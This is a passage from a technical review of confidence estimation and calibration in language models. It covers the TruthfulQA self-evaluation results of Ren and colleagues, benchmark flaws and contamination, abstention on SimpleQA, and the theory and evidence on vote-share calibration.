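Lin and colleagues marked the original answers by hand. As a cheaper substitute, they fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 model, GPT-judge, on about 22,000 answers labelled true or false. It agreed with human marks on 90–96% of answers from models left out of its training (Ren and colleagues give the range as 90–95%). On the human participant's answers, 94% of which were true, its accuracy was 89.5%, lower than the 94% a grader would have scored by marking every answer true. Its high agreement with human marks on the error-prone models of 2021 therefore doesn't guarantee the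 same for models that are usually right.

An outside researcher who checked 100 questions disagreed with the reference answers on 7% of them, though Lin and colleagues suspect some of these disagreements were the researcher's own mistakes.

Grading errors also distort the confidence metrics. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are true and the grader mislabels a random 5–10% of all answers. A confidence score with a true AUROC of 0.80 would then have a measured AUROC of only 0.74–0.77, because some true answers are marked false and some false ones are marked true. Errors that depend on an answer's wording could raise or lower the measured AUROC.

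### The 2023 comparison

Ren and colleagues drew four answers to each question at temperature 1.0 and removed duplicates. They used two models, Google's PaLM-2 Large and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Each method picks one of the remaining answers and gives it a confidence score.

| Method | Answer it picks | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | most probable text | log-probability of the text |
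| Length-normalized likelihood | highest average log-probability per token | that average |
| Sample and Select | the model's choice from a lettered list | log-probability of the letter |
| Sample and Select + none | the same, with "None of the above" added to the list but not allowed to win | minus the probability of "None of the above" |
| Sample and Eval | highest P(True) | that P(True) |
| Sample and Eval + candidates | highest P(True), with all candidates shown in the prompt | that P(True) |
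| Hybrid | as in Sample and Select | P(True) of the chosen answer |
| Hybrid + none | as in Sample and Select + none | P(True) minus the probability of "None of the above" |

Ren and colleagues left out majority vote and other measures based on repetition because these are hard to compute for long free-text answers, so their results can't show whether any of the scoring methods they compare beats a majority vote.

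The results below are in percent. Ren and colleagues call AUROC "Calibration-AUC". They could not run the versions with "None of the above" on GPT-3 because its interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens.

| Method | PaLM-2 accuracy | PaLM-2 AUROC | PaLM-2 Selective-AUC | GPT-3 accuracy | GPT-3 AUROC | GPT-3 Selective-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 48.23 | 39.80 | 33.63 | 67.19 | 40.50 | 49.76 |
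| Length-normalized likelihood | 52.75 | 50.09 | 42.15 | 67.19 | 42.06 | 50.22 |
| Sample and Select | 58.26 | 53.17 | 48.59 | 72.24 | 47.97 | 56.75 |
| Sample and Select + none | 58.13 | 72.59 | 56.61 | – | – | – |
| Sample and Eval | 59.12 | 73.79 | 58.19 | 67.83 | 48.47 | 53.28 |
| Sample and Eval + candidates | 59.00 | 68.78 | 55.70 | 68.48 | 51.36 | 55.28 |
| Hybrid | 58.26 | 73.76 | 57.38 | 72.24 | 51.66 | 58.46 |
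| Hybrid + none | 58.14 | 75.34 | 58.10 | – | – | – |

Sequence likelihood has an AUROC well below 50 on both models, so its wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than its right ones. This is unsurprising, since TruthfulQA targets questions where a popular falsehood is the likely reply. Length also seems to matter, since normalizing for it brings PaLM-2 up to chance, but it leaves GPT-3 at 42.

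### Same answers, different confidence

Sample and Select and the hybrid return the same answer to every question, so both have an accuracy of 58.26% on PaLM-2. Their AUROCs differ (53.17 for Sample and Select, 73.76 for the hybrid) only because they assign different confidence scores to those answers.

The letter's probability is a poor measure of confidence because it depends on the other candidates. Suppose all four candidates for one question are true but worded differently. The model spreads its choice among them, which Ren and colleagues call "probability dispersion", and the top letter gets only 0.3. Suppose all four candidates for another question are false. The model still has to choose among them, and it gives 0.8 to the one that resembles a popular belief. Sample and Select then has far more confidence in the false answer.

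They tried to limit the dispersion by using the letter's raw log-probability, without rescaling the letters' probabilities to add up to one, but this score still depends on the other answers in the list. P(True) scores one answer at a time, so it could give 0.9 to the true answer and 0.3 to the false one, whatever the alternatives.

In the earlier notation, s(x, y) = a(x) + b(x, y), the letter probabilities are good for comparing b between candidates but contain little information about a, the part that varies from question to question. Adding a "None of the above" option restores some of that information. Its probability should be low when at least one candidate is true, however many are, and high when none is. Using it to measure confidence raised PaLM-2's AUROC from 53.17 to 72.59 and changed accuracy by one question in 817. The option addresses both dispersion and forced choice, so we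 can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

Showing PaLM-2 the other candidates in the P(True) prompt lowered AUROC from 73.79 to 68.78. Kadavath and colleagues had found that showing a model its other samples helped, but mainly on tasks with short answers, whereas TruthfulQA answers are full sentences.

The P(True) prompt asks whether an answer is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", whereas GPT-judge grades only truth. An evasive answer could therefore get a low P(True) score but pass GPT-judge, which would lower P(True)'s AUROC even if the low score was reasonable.

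### A larger area without a better ranking

On GPT-3, Sample and Select has a slightly lower AUROC than Sample and Eval (47.97 against 48.47) but a higher Selective-AUC (56.75 against 53.28) because it is more accurate. It answers 72.24% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.83% for Sample and Eval, so its accuracy–coverage curve starts 4.4 points higher. Dividing each method's Selective-AUC by its accuracy gives 0.786 for both, so ranking affects both areas in the same proportion, and the gap between them comes entirely from the choice of answers.

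Neither ranking is useful. With about 590 right answers and 227 wrong ones, a random ranking would have an expected AUROC of 50, with a standard error of about 2.3 points. All four self-evaluation methods tested on GPT-3 score between 47.97 and 51.66, within one standard error of chance. Ren and colleagues conclude that self-evaluation improves confidence as well as accuracy, but on GPT-3 confidence improves only relative to likelihood, which ranks answers worse than chance. Comparing the candidates helped GPT-3 choose an answer, but none of these scores reliably identified which questions it should decline.

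### Which differences are larger than chance?

The six self-evaluation methods on PaLM-2 have accuracies between 58.13% and 59.12%. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.7 points for 58% on 817 questions, so the six are too close to rank reliably. Their lead of more than five points over length-normalized likelihood is better supported, because it would exceed two standard errors of the difference even if the methods had been tested on separate sets of questions.

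The methods choose from the same samples, so a more sensitive test would count the questions on which only one of two methods was right. On PaLM-2, Sample and Eval beat Sample and Select by seven questions, 483 to 476. By the usual 5% standard, this lead would be significant only if the two methods differed in correctness on no more than about a dozen questions, which seems unlikely with up to four different candidates per question. Ren and colleagues describe Sample and Eval as slightly less accurate than Sample and Select. This fits their GPT-3 results, where Sample and Select leads by about 36 questions, but not their PaLM-2 results.

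On this benchmark, an AUROC near 74 has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 20-point gap between the hybrid and Sample and Select is therefore well established, but the order of the top four methods on PaLM-2, which score from 72.59 to 75.34, is not. Ren and colleagues judge the hybrid with "None of the above" best overall. But on PaLM-2, plain Sample and Eval has slightly higher accuracy and Selective-AUC, and it needs one round of self-evaluation instead of two. The case for the hybrid is stronger on GPT-3, where it matches the accuracy of Sample and Select and has the largest area.

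Changing the order of the lettered options made little difference. Averaging over all possible orders changed Sample and Select's accuracy on PaLM-2 from 58.26% to 58.87% and its AUROC from 53.17 to 52.13, and both changes are within the noise.

### What Selective-AUC covers in this study

The Selective-AUC values are lower than the definition in the previous section would give. Under that definition, a random ranking has an expected area equal to its accuracy. Length-normalized likelihood on PaLM-2 is almost exactly random, with an AUROC of 50.09, but its area is only 0.80 times its accuracy (42.15 to 52.75). In the same paper's summarization tests, sequence likelihood has an AUROC of 49.75 and the same ratio (52.63 to 65.80). The plotted curves stop at 80% abstention, which matches this ratio.

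These figures suggest that Ren and colleagues measured the area over abstention rates from 0 to 80% without dividing by 0.8, though they do not say so. If this is right, dividing by 0.8 gives the average accuracy over that range.

| Model and method | Accuracy with no abstention | Average accuracy from 0 to 80% abstention |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2, Sample and Select | 58.3% | 60.7% |
| PaLM-2, Sample and Eval | 59.1% | 72.7% |
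| PaLM-2, Hybrid | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-3, Sample and Select | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| GPT-3, Sample and Eval | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| GPT-3, Hybrid | 72.2% | 73.1% |

A perfect ranking of the PaLM-2 answers chosen by Sample and Select would average about 87% over the same range. The hybrid ranks the same answers and gets 47% of the way from a random ranking to a perfect one, compared with 9% for Sample and Select. The published areas are not directly comparable with those from studies that average over the full range of coverage.

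Ren and colleagues suggest that a system reply "Sorry, I don't know" when its confidence is low. TruthfulQA would mark that reply as truthful, but the selective curve leaves the question out. Counting refusals as truthful would therefore raise the score of any method that abstained instead of answering wrongly, and a system that always abstained would get full marks.

### Revising the answers raised accuracy and lowered AUROC

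In another experiment, PaLM-2 criticized and revised each sampled answer, and the eight methods then chose among the revisions.

| Method | Accuracy before → after | AUROC before → after | Selective-AUC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample and Select | 58.26 → 64.87 | 53.17 → 50.41 | 48.59 → 52.40 |
| Sample and Eval | 59.12 → 66.34 | 73.79 → 70.55 | 58.19 → 61.81 |
| Hybrid | 58.26 → 64.87 | 73.76 → 71.35 | 57.38 → 61.11 |
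| Hybrid + none | 58.14 → 64.50 | 75.34 → 72.72 | 58.10 → 61.44 |

Revision raised accuracy by 6.4 to 7.7 points across the eight methods. Ren and colleagues write that it also improved calibration, but the Calibration-AUC they report fell for all eight. Several of the drops are small enough to be noise, and they aren't independent because the methods share their candidates, but there is no sign that revision improved ranking. Selective-AUC rose for every method because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss in ranking.

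One plausible explanation is that revision and P(True) rely on the same knowledge. If the model corrects the errors it can recognize, most of the remaining errors are ones it can't recognize, and P(True) gives those high confidence.

### The advantage mostly disappears on summaries

Ren and colleagues repeated the test with PaLM-2 on 1,000 Reddit posts from TL;DR, a summarization dataset. The grader was a reward model that predicted human ratings with 71.34% accuracy.

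| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Selective-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 65.8 | 49.8 | 52.6 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 69.4 | 53.2 | 56.9 |
| Sample and Select | 70.2 | 46.7 | 54.7 |
| Sample and Eval | 68.7 | 52.3 | 56.1 |
| Sample and Eval + candidates | 70.2 | 55.2 | 57.9 |
| Hybrid + none | 70.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 |

Self-evaluation improves on raw sequence likelihood here, but it has no consistent lead over length-normalized likelihood, which slightly beats Sample and Eval on all three metrics. An AUROC near 50 has a standard error of about two points in this test, and only Sample and Eval with the other candidates is clearly above chance. The noisy grader must account for some of the low AUROCs, since grading errors pull AUROC towards 50. The task may also contribute, because summaries differ by degrees of quality, and a yes-or-no question about whether one is "concise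 and comprehensive" may not separate them well.

### Flaws and contamination in TruthfulQA

Researchers have found serious problems in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice versions, which ask a model to pick from prepared answers. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question, because patterns in the options revealed the answer. For example, several false options were often variations on one another. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that pairs one correct answer with one incorrect answer, similar in format and length where possible. They thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested on it, was probably close to human performance.

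In the new version, surface features of the answers still help to identify the correct ones. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six such features, including length, hedging and use of negation. Without access to the questions, it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. When the count of negative words was removed, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. They acknowledge that negation is partly a legitimate clue, because the right response to a misconception is often a denial. They also released a subset of 476 of the 790 pairs, chosen so that these features barely separate the answers (AUROC 0.528).

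Ren and colleagues used free-form answers, so their methods had no prepared options to exploit. GPT-judge could reintroduce the same problem, because about 6,900 of its training examples were the benchmark's own reference answers. If it learned from them to favour negative or hedged wording, a method that preferred such wording would score higher without being more truthful. Even so, *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), a study of TruthfulQA in several languages, gives some reason to prefer free-form tests. It reports that marks from a language-model judge followed human judgments more closely than multiple-choice metrics did.

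TruthfulQA has also entered at least one model's training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that the developers' data pipeline selected parts of datasets by name. It included TruthfulQA because its only published part has a label that normally marks data for training or validation. The developers don't report a TruthfulQA score, but the same mistake let in material from GPQA, which they did use to evaluate the model. They did not detect the mistake through their routine monitoring of training. TruthfulQA's questions and answers have been public since 2021, so other developers could easily have made the same mistake without noticing. Memorized answers would raise accuracy and could also make a confidence score look better than it would on new questions.

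### Has the 2023 order held?

Xia and colleagues ran the broadest of the later tests, on Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered each question once at temperature 0.1, then 20 more times at temperature 1 for the methods that needed more samples. All methods scored the same low-temperature answer, so accuracy was equal and any difference in area came from how the methods ranked the answers. The same model also graded the answers, which makes the grades less reliable.

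| Benchmark | Best by AUROC | Best by area under the accuracy–coverage curve | Weak methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | stated confidence | stated confidence | perplexity, a score from the model's hidden states |
| TriviaQA | entailment between samples | semantic entropy from cluster shares | stated confidence, perplexity |
| SimpleQA | stated confidence, P(True) | length-normalized entropy | entailment between samples, semantic entropy from cluster shares |

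Stated confidence here is the confidence that the model puts into words in a second turn, after answering. Perplexity ranks answers in the same order as length-normalized likelihood, and it again performed close to chance on TruthfulQA, so that part of the 2023 result has held with another model and another format. The success of stated confidence also fits the earlier finding that asking a model about its answer works better on this benchmark than using the probability of the text.

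The order differs on other question sets. On TriviaQA, methods based on the meaning of repeated samples did best, and stated confidence was among the worst. The reverse was true on SimpleQA, a harder set of short factual questions. This test also does not show whether the hybrid is better than P(True) alone, because every method was given the same answer and the test did not involve choosing between candidates.

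The SimpleQA result also depends on how much of the curve the area includes. Length-normalized entropy, which measures uncertainty per token across the samples, came first because its accuracy kept rising after the system had rejected 80% of the questions, while the other methods' accuracy fell. Ren and colleagues' numbers suggest that they stopped at 80%, in which case their version of the metric would have excluded this difference.

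More recent studies also tend to evaluate confidence separately from the choice of answer. *TRACE* (2026) has all methods score the same generated answer on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and two other benchmarks. It computes AUROC from raw scores and the Brier score from calibrated probabilities, and averages both over 20 random data splits. This design compares confidence estimates fairly, but it can't show whether a method improves the answers. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares likelihood with the model's verification of its own answers on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and treats self-verification as a signal that is more useful in some conditions than in others.

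These newer tests on TruthfulQA also show that calibration can improve without any change in ranking. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that temperature scaling, which adjusts probabilities with one fitted number, cut ECE by a factor of three to four for Qwen and Mistral models. AURC stayed at 0.001 because the rescaling didn't change the order of the answers. An AURC that low is only possible if the grader marks no more than about 5% of the answers wrong, compared with more than 40% in the 2023 test on PaLM-2. With so few errors, the TruthfulQA results are weak evidence about which method ranks answers best. The study also found that methods that score each claim in an answer separately did worse when a model confidently accepted a question's false premise.

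### Newer benchmarks of short facts

OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), partly because older question sets had become too easy for models. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that SimpleQA had wrong labels, conflicting sources and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Their cleaned version has 1,000 questions. They also set explicit margins of error for numerical answers, and told the grader to count a list of guesses as "not attempted" unless the model commits to one.

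Haas and colleagues tested 13 models without search tools and reported how often each attempted an answer. Six of them show the range.

| Model | Right answers among all questions | Questions attempted | Right answers among those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 98.9% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 94.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 97.0% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 35.5% | 54.1% |
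| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 40.4% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5% | 33.9% | 36.9% |

Haas and colleagues call the first column accuracy, but it counts a declined question as a failure, so it differs from accuracy when a model must answer every question. When they answered, Claude Opus 4 was right 54.1% of the time and GPT-5 about 53.8%, though GPT-5 answered more than two and a half times as many questions. If GPT-5 had declined questions at random until it answered only 35.5% of them, as Claude Opus 4 did, it would still have been right on about 53.8% of those it answered. Claude Opus 4's 54.1% is therefore not enough to show that it chose well which questions to decline. Showing that would require its accuracy when it had to answer every question. If that were 30%, declining would have helped a great deal, but if it were 54%, declining would have made almost no difference.

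These figures describe whole models, each at a single level of coverage, and don't compare ways of combining samples. How often a model declines to answer also depends on its training and instructions, as well as on its knowledge. Researchers could use a benchmark like this as a harder version of the 2023 test if they drew several answers per question, required a final answer to every question, and reported both accuracy and AUROC for each method.

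## Does agreement between samples give a calibrated confidence?

A vote share measures how often the model gives an answer across samples, so a share of 70% doesn't by itself mean the answer has a 70% chance of being right. Drawing more samples measures the share more precisely, but it can't make the share a calibrated confidence.

### What vote share converges to

Suppose a model gives answer a to question x with probability p(a|x). Call its most likely answer a\*(x) and the probability of that answer s(x). As the number of samples N grows, the fraction of samples giving each answer approaches that answer's probability. Unless two answers tie for first place, the majority vote therefore settles on a\*(x), and

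vote share → s(x), correctness → z\*(x), which is either 0 or 1

The share ends up at some value such as 0.7, while the answer ends up permanently right or permanently wrong. Calibration in the limit therefore puts a condition on groups of questions. For every value s that occurs,

P(z\*(x) = 1 | s(x) = s) = s

Agreement between samples is a calibrated confidence only if it matches how often the most common answer is right. For example, among questions on which the model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer must be right on 70% of the questions. Sampling does not guarantee this, because the samples could agree just as often whether that answer was right on all of those questions or none of them.

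An example with two types of question shows what can go wrong. On half the questions, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.8 and one wrong answer with probability 0.2. On the other half, it gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and one wrong answer with probability 0.6. The table shows the results of majority voting, with each possible vote share as its own bin for ECE.

| Samples | Accuracy | Average vote share | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
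|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.624 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.630 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 21 | 0.587 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Unlimited | 0.500 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

With unlimited samples, the vote is right on every question of the first type, with a share of 0.8, and wrong on every question of the second type, with a share of 0.6. Accuracy is 0.5, below the 0.6 of a single sample. Every right answer has a higher share than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1.0. But the share is 0.2 below accuracy on the first type and 0.6 above it on the second, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

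Overall accuracy rises at first because five samples raise it from 0.80 to 0.94 on the first type and lower it only from 0.40 to 0.32 on the second. ECE is lowest at five samples because, with so few votes, questions of both types often get the same vote share, and their opposite errors partly cancel inside each bin. More samples separate the types, so the errors cancel less and ECE rises.

The Brier score improves all the way down the table, though the gains level off as the number of samples grows. Between five samples and the limit, accuracy falls by 13 points and ECE triples, and a plot of the Brier score alone would not show either change.

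A rescaling that takes 0.8 to 1 and 0.6 to 0 would remove the whole calibration error, but the accuracy would stay at 0.5.

Whenever unlimited voting is less accurate than a single sample, the limiting vote shares are too high on average, by at least the accuracy lost. On any question, a single sample is right with probability at most s(x), since no answer is more probable than the favourite. Single-sample accuracy therefore can't exceed the average limiting vote share. If the shares are calibrated, their average equals the accuracy of the vote, so unlimited voting is at least as accurate as a single sample. In the example, voting loses 0.10 in accuracy and the average share is too high by 0.20.

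### Why crowds of people err in the other direction

When human annotators vote on labels, the winning label's share of the vote tends to be lower than its probability of being correct. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found this underconfidence in a study of 39 human-labelled datasets. The ECE of majority vote averaged 12.0 percentage points, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 10.6.

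Suppose each annotator independently answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. As more annotators are added, the chance that the majority answer is correct approaches 100%, but the share of annotators who chose it stays near 70%.

Singer and colleagues prove a general version, assuming that votes are independent given the true label and that the crowd's average behaviour converges as the crowd grows. All items with the same true label then approach the same vote shares. These shares become calibrated only if they approach 100% for the correct label, so a vote that still makes errors in the limit can't be calibrated.

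Repeated samples from one model don't satisfy the first assumption. They are independent given the question, but not given only the true label, because a question the model tends to get wrong makes errors more likely in every sample. The share of samples that agree on an answer can therefore be a calibrated confidence even when it is below 100%, but it can also be far too high if the samples often share a mistake.

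In the same paper, Singer and colleagues compare human annotators with a crowd of different language models at judging whether one sentence follows from another, using 800 sentence pairs. Majority vote had an ECE of 16.9 points with ten human judgments per pair and 1.5 points with eleven models. They describe both as underconfident, though the models' error is small. The comparison covers only one yes-or-no task, and voting across eleven models differs from sampling one model eleven times.

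### Favourable results from earlier models

The best results for agreement between samples come from models released up to 2024. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they still show under what conditions agreement worked.

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, tested Google's PaLM. They used the greedy answer as the final answer, drew ten more samples at temperature 0.5, and took the fraction that matched the greedy answer as the confidence. This differs slightly from vote share, because the greedy answer need not be the most common one. Every method scored the same answer, so accuracy was the same for all of them. The last column below gives the largest fraction of questions that PaLM could answer while staying at least 80% accurate.

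| Questions | Confidence | AUROC | ECE | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, unambiguous only | Sequence likelihood | 0.843 | 0.141 | 44.2% |
| | Agreement | 0.830 | 0.103 | 45.4% |
| | P(True) | 0.712 | 0.242 | 9.0% |
| TriviaQA | Sequence likelihood | 0.826 | 0.205 | 87.6% |
| | Agreement | 0.844 | 0.052 | 88.1% |
| | P(True) | 0.740 | 0.199 | 81.8% |
| AmbigQA | Sequence likelihood | 0.731 | 0.316 | 17.4% |
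| | Agreement | 0.821 | 0.120 | 26.2% |

Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and AmbigQA contains searches that raters judged ambiguous, such as "Where does the new fallout game take place?" For these, PaLM wrote an interpretation of the question and then answered it, and the grader accepted the right answer to any listed interpretation.

Agreement had a clear advantage over likelihood on ambiguous questions. Uncertainty about what a question means leads the model's samples to follow different interpretations and reach different answers, which lowers agreement. The likelihood of a single text reflects this uncertainty less directly. Cole and colleagues point out that the interpretations also make some texts longer, which distorts likelihood, so ambiguity may not explain the whole gap.

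Agreement's advantage over likelihood was smaller on clear questions, and it disappeared in Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of the model. On the unambiguous Natural Questions, likelihood beat agreement on both AUROC (0.833 against 0.797) and ECE (0.098 against 0.137). Agreement stayed well ahead on AmbigQA, with 52.9% coverage at 80% accuracy against 27.3% for likelihood.

In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test of eleven models on nine datasets, which covered mathematics, multi-step questions, planning and relational reasoning. They drew 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4 and averaged the results over five styles of prompt. With GPT-4, vote share had a Brier score of 0.119, compared with 0.154 for the better of two kinds of verbalized confidence. With Codex, an older OpenAI model, vote share scored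 0.151, compared with 0.179 for P(True) with eight worked examples.

For the eight open models, agreement was compared only with length-normalized likelihood, because the other methods required too much computation. Agreement had a much better Brier score, for example 0.154 against 0.252 on LLaMA-70B, but this was the weakest set of alternatives it was tested against. Vote share's Brier score improved with model size, from 0.232 for LLaMA-7B to 0.154 for LLaMA-70B, and worsened with instruction tuning, from 0.183 to 0.216 for Mistral-7B. Because the Brier score also reflects resolution and accuracy, none of these results isolate calibration.

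Vote share is one of several ways to measure agreement between samples. Lyu and colleagues also tried the lead over the runner-up and a score based on entropy. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) added a product of pairwise comparisons in *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*. They also used the number of distinct answers, as did Cole and colleagues. The table applies all five measures to the South Pole example, in which eight samples split 5, 2 and 1. Here nᵢ is the number of samples giving the i-th most common answer, pᵢ = nᵢ/N, and m is the number of distinct answers.

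| Measure | Formula | Value for 5, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | n₁/N | 0.63 |
| Lead over the runner-up | (n₁ − n₂)/N | 0.38 |
| One minus normalized entropy | 1 + (Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)/ln m | 0.18 |
| Distinct answers | 1 − m/N | 0.63 |
| Pairwise comparisons | product of n₁/(n₁ + nⱼ) over all j > 1 | 0.60 |

The same eight samples give confidences from 0.18 to 0.63 depending on the measure, and at most one of these values can match how often such answers are right. Lyu and colleagues describe one model that splits its samples 50% to 49% between two answers, and another that gives one answer 50% of the time and spreads the rest over nine others. Vote share is 0.50 in both cases, but the lead over the runner-up is 0.01 in the first and about 0.44 in the second. In their tests, vote share did best for Codex and most open models, while the lead and the entropy score did slightly better for GPT-3.5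 and GPT-4.

Wang, Song and colleagues compared vote share with P(True) on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (free-form numeric answers) and MathQA (multiple choice), drawing 16 samples per problem. Vote share had the better Brier score for all four models on both sets, but not always the better ECE. For Mixtral-8×7B on GSM8K, P(True) had a better ECE than vote share (0.070 against 0.173) but a worse Brier score (0.201 against 0.156). They attribute low ECEs of this kind to confidences that fall into only a few bins, as in the extreme case of Methods A and C.

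Their results also suggest that the same model's vote share can be too low on one benchmark and too high on another. The pairwise measure is never higher than vote share, so switching to it lowers the confidence. For Mistral-7B, the switch raised ECE from 0.148 to 0.248 on GSM8K, consistent with vote share already being too low, and reduced it from 0.091 to 0.052 on MathQA, consistent with vote share being too high. The answer format is a plausible cause. Wrong answers to a free-form problem can scatter over many numbers, so an answer with only a modest share of the votes may still be right, whereas wrong answers to a multiple-choice question are limited to a few options.

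For *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, OpenAI researchers used far more samples. They asked each SimpleQA question 100 times at temperature 1, grouped identical strings, and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model. For o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, frequency roughly matched accuracy, but the models' stated confidences were consistently too high. The researchers published these results as a plot without an ECE, so they can't be compared with the other results.

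Two features of that experiment affect calibration in opposite directions. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models got it wrong. Like TruthfulQA's filter, this makes agreement a weaker sign of correctness, so vote share should look overconfident. Matching exact strings lowers the measured frequency of answers that can be worded in several ways, so it should make vote share look underconfident. The close match for o1-preview may be partly due to these two effects cancelling.

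### Recent cases where samples agree too much

In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, to decide yes or no whether a student's science answer met one item on a marking scheme. They compared two measures of confidence, the level of agreement among five votes and a rating from 1 to 10 that the model stated in a single reply. The stated rating was better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for vote share, which took five times as many model calls.

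Vote share did badly because it hardly varied. The five votes were unanimous in 89.5% of cases, split four to one in 6.1%, and split three to two in 4.5%. The average share was therefore 0.97, while the voted marks were right about 74% of the time. This difference of 0.23 accounts for essentially all of the ECE.

It also made vote share nearly useless for selective prediction, because no threshold can separate one unanimous vote from another. On short science answers, the four larger models could have marked 31% of cases automatically with at most 10% errors using stated confidence, but only 0.4% using vote share. Stated confidence was the better signal, but both were weak. Across the datasets and model sizes, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.64 for stated confidence and from 0.54 to 0.58 for vote share.

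Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found the same overconfidence in eight open models answering questions about medical scans. They drew 20 samples per question and grouped free-text answers by meaning. Average confidence exceeded accuracy in all eight models, by 19 to 34 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, was right 60.5% of the time with an average confidence of 94.3%. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated.

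In this study, though, agreement was better calibrated overall than stated confidence, the reverse of the result for marking. The order also varied between models, so neither method is reliably better calibrated across tasks and models. On open-ended questions, InternVL3-8B had a calibration error of 0.228 with agreement and 0.352 with stated confidence, while Qwen3-VL-8B had 0.400 and 0.363. These figures use a version of ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin.

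Rescaling helped much more than switching between the two. Byun and colleagues used questions with known answers to fit Platt scaling, which passes the confidence through an S-shaped curve with two parameters. For Qwen3-VL-8B's sampled answers to open-ended questions, the calibration error fell from 0.400 to 0.098. AUROC stayed at 0.643 because it depends only on the order of the confidences, which a strictly increasing function preserves.

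### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Improving the ranking requires new information, and agreement and stated confidence each provide some that the other lacks. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested this on 17 tasks with three open models that reason at length before answering: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. The researchers drew ten samples per question, each with a stated confidence, and repeatedly picked random subsets to simulate drawing fewer samples.

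The final answer was always the majority answer â, with ties broken at random. They compared its vote share, the average confidence stated in the samples that gave it, and a weighted average of the two,

combined = λ · (vote share of â) + (1 − λ) · (average stated confidence in â)

with λ = 0.5. The stated confidences affect only the confidence here. In confidence-weighted voting, they would also help decide which answer wins.

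The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over models and tasks.

| Confidence | Samples | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Stated | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Vote share | 2 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Vote share | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Combined | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Combined | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

In all three fields, the combined score from two samples ranked answers better than either signal alone from eight samples. The second sample did not make the answers more accurate, because choosing at random when two samples disagree gives the same expected accuracy as drawing one sample.

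With two samples, vote share can only be 1 or 0.5, so all questions on which the samples agree get the same score, as do all questions on which they disagree. Averaging vote share with stated confidence can break these ties. If the samples agree on two questions but the stated confidences are 90% and 60%, the combined scores are 0.95 and 0.80. The average also separates questions that have the same stated confidence but different vote shares. If the stated confidence is 90% on both questions but the samples agree only on the first, the scores are 0.95 and 0.70.

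The two signals were only weakly correlated when there were few samples and became more alike as the number grew, which fits the shrinking gains beyond two samples. Almost any weighting λ strictly between 0 and 1 gave similar results.

Some tasks differ from the averages. Eight samples with vote share alone slightly beat two with the combined score on AIME (60 competition mathematics problems) and on law, and eight stated confidences slightly beat it on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). AIME also accounts for more than half of the improvement in mathematics over a single stated confidence. The gain on AIME was 23.1 points, with large sampling error, compared with an average of 7.9 on the other two mathematics tasks. Combining still has an advantage without AIME, but a smaller one.

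Agreement may also be a weaker signal in models that reason for longer. With similar token budgets, gpt-oss-20b's vote share ranked answers less well at its high reasoning setting than at its low one. A model that reasons for longer can consider and discard several answers before giving one, so some of its uncertainty may no longer appear as disagreement between samples.

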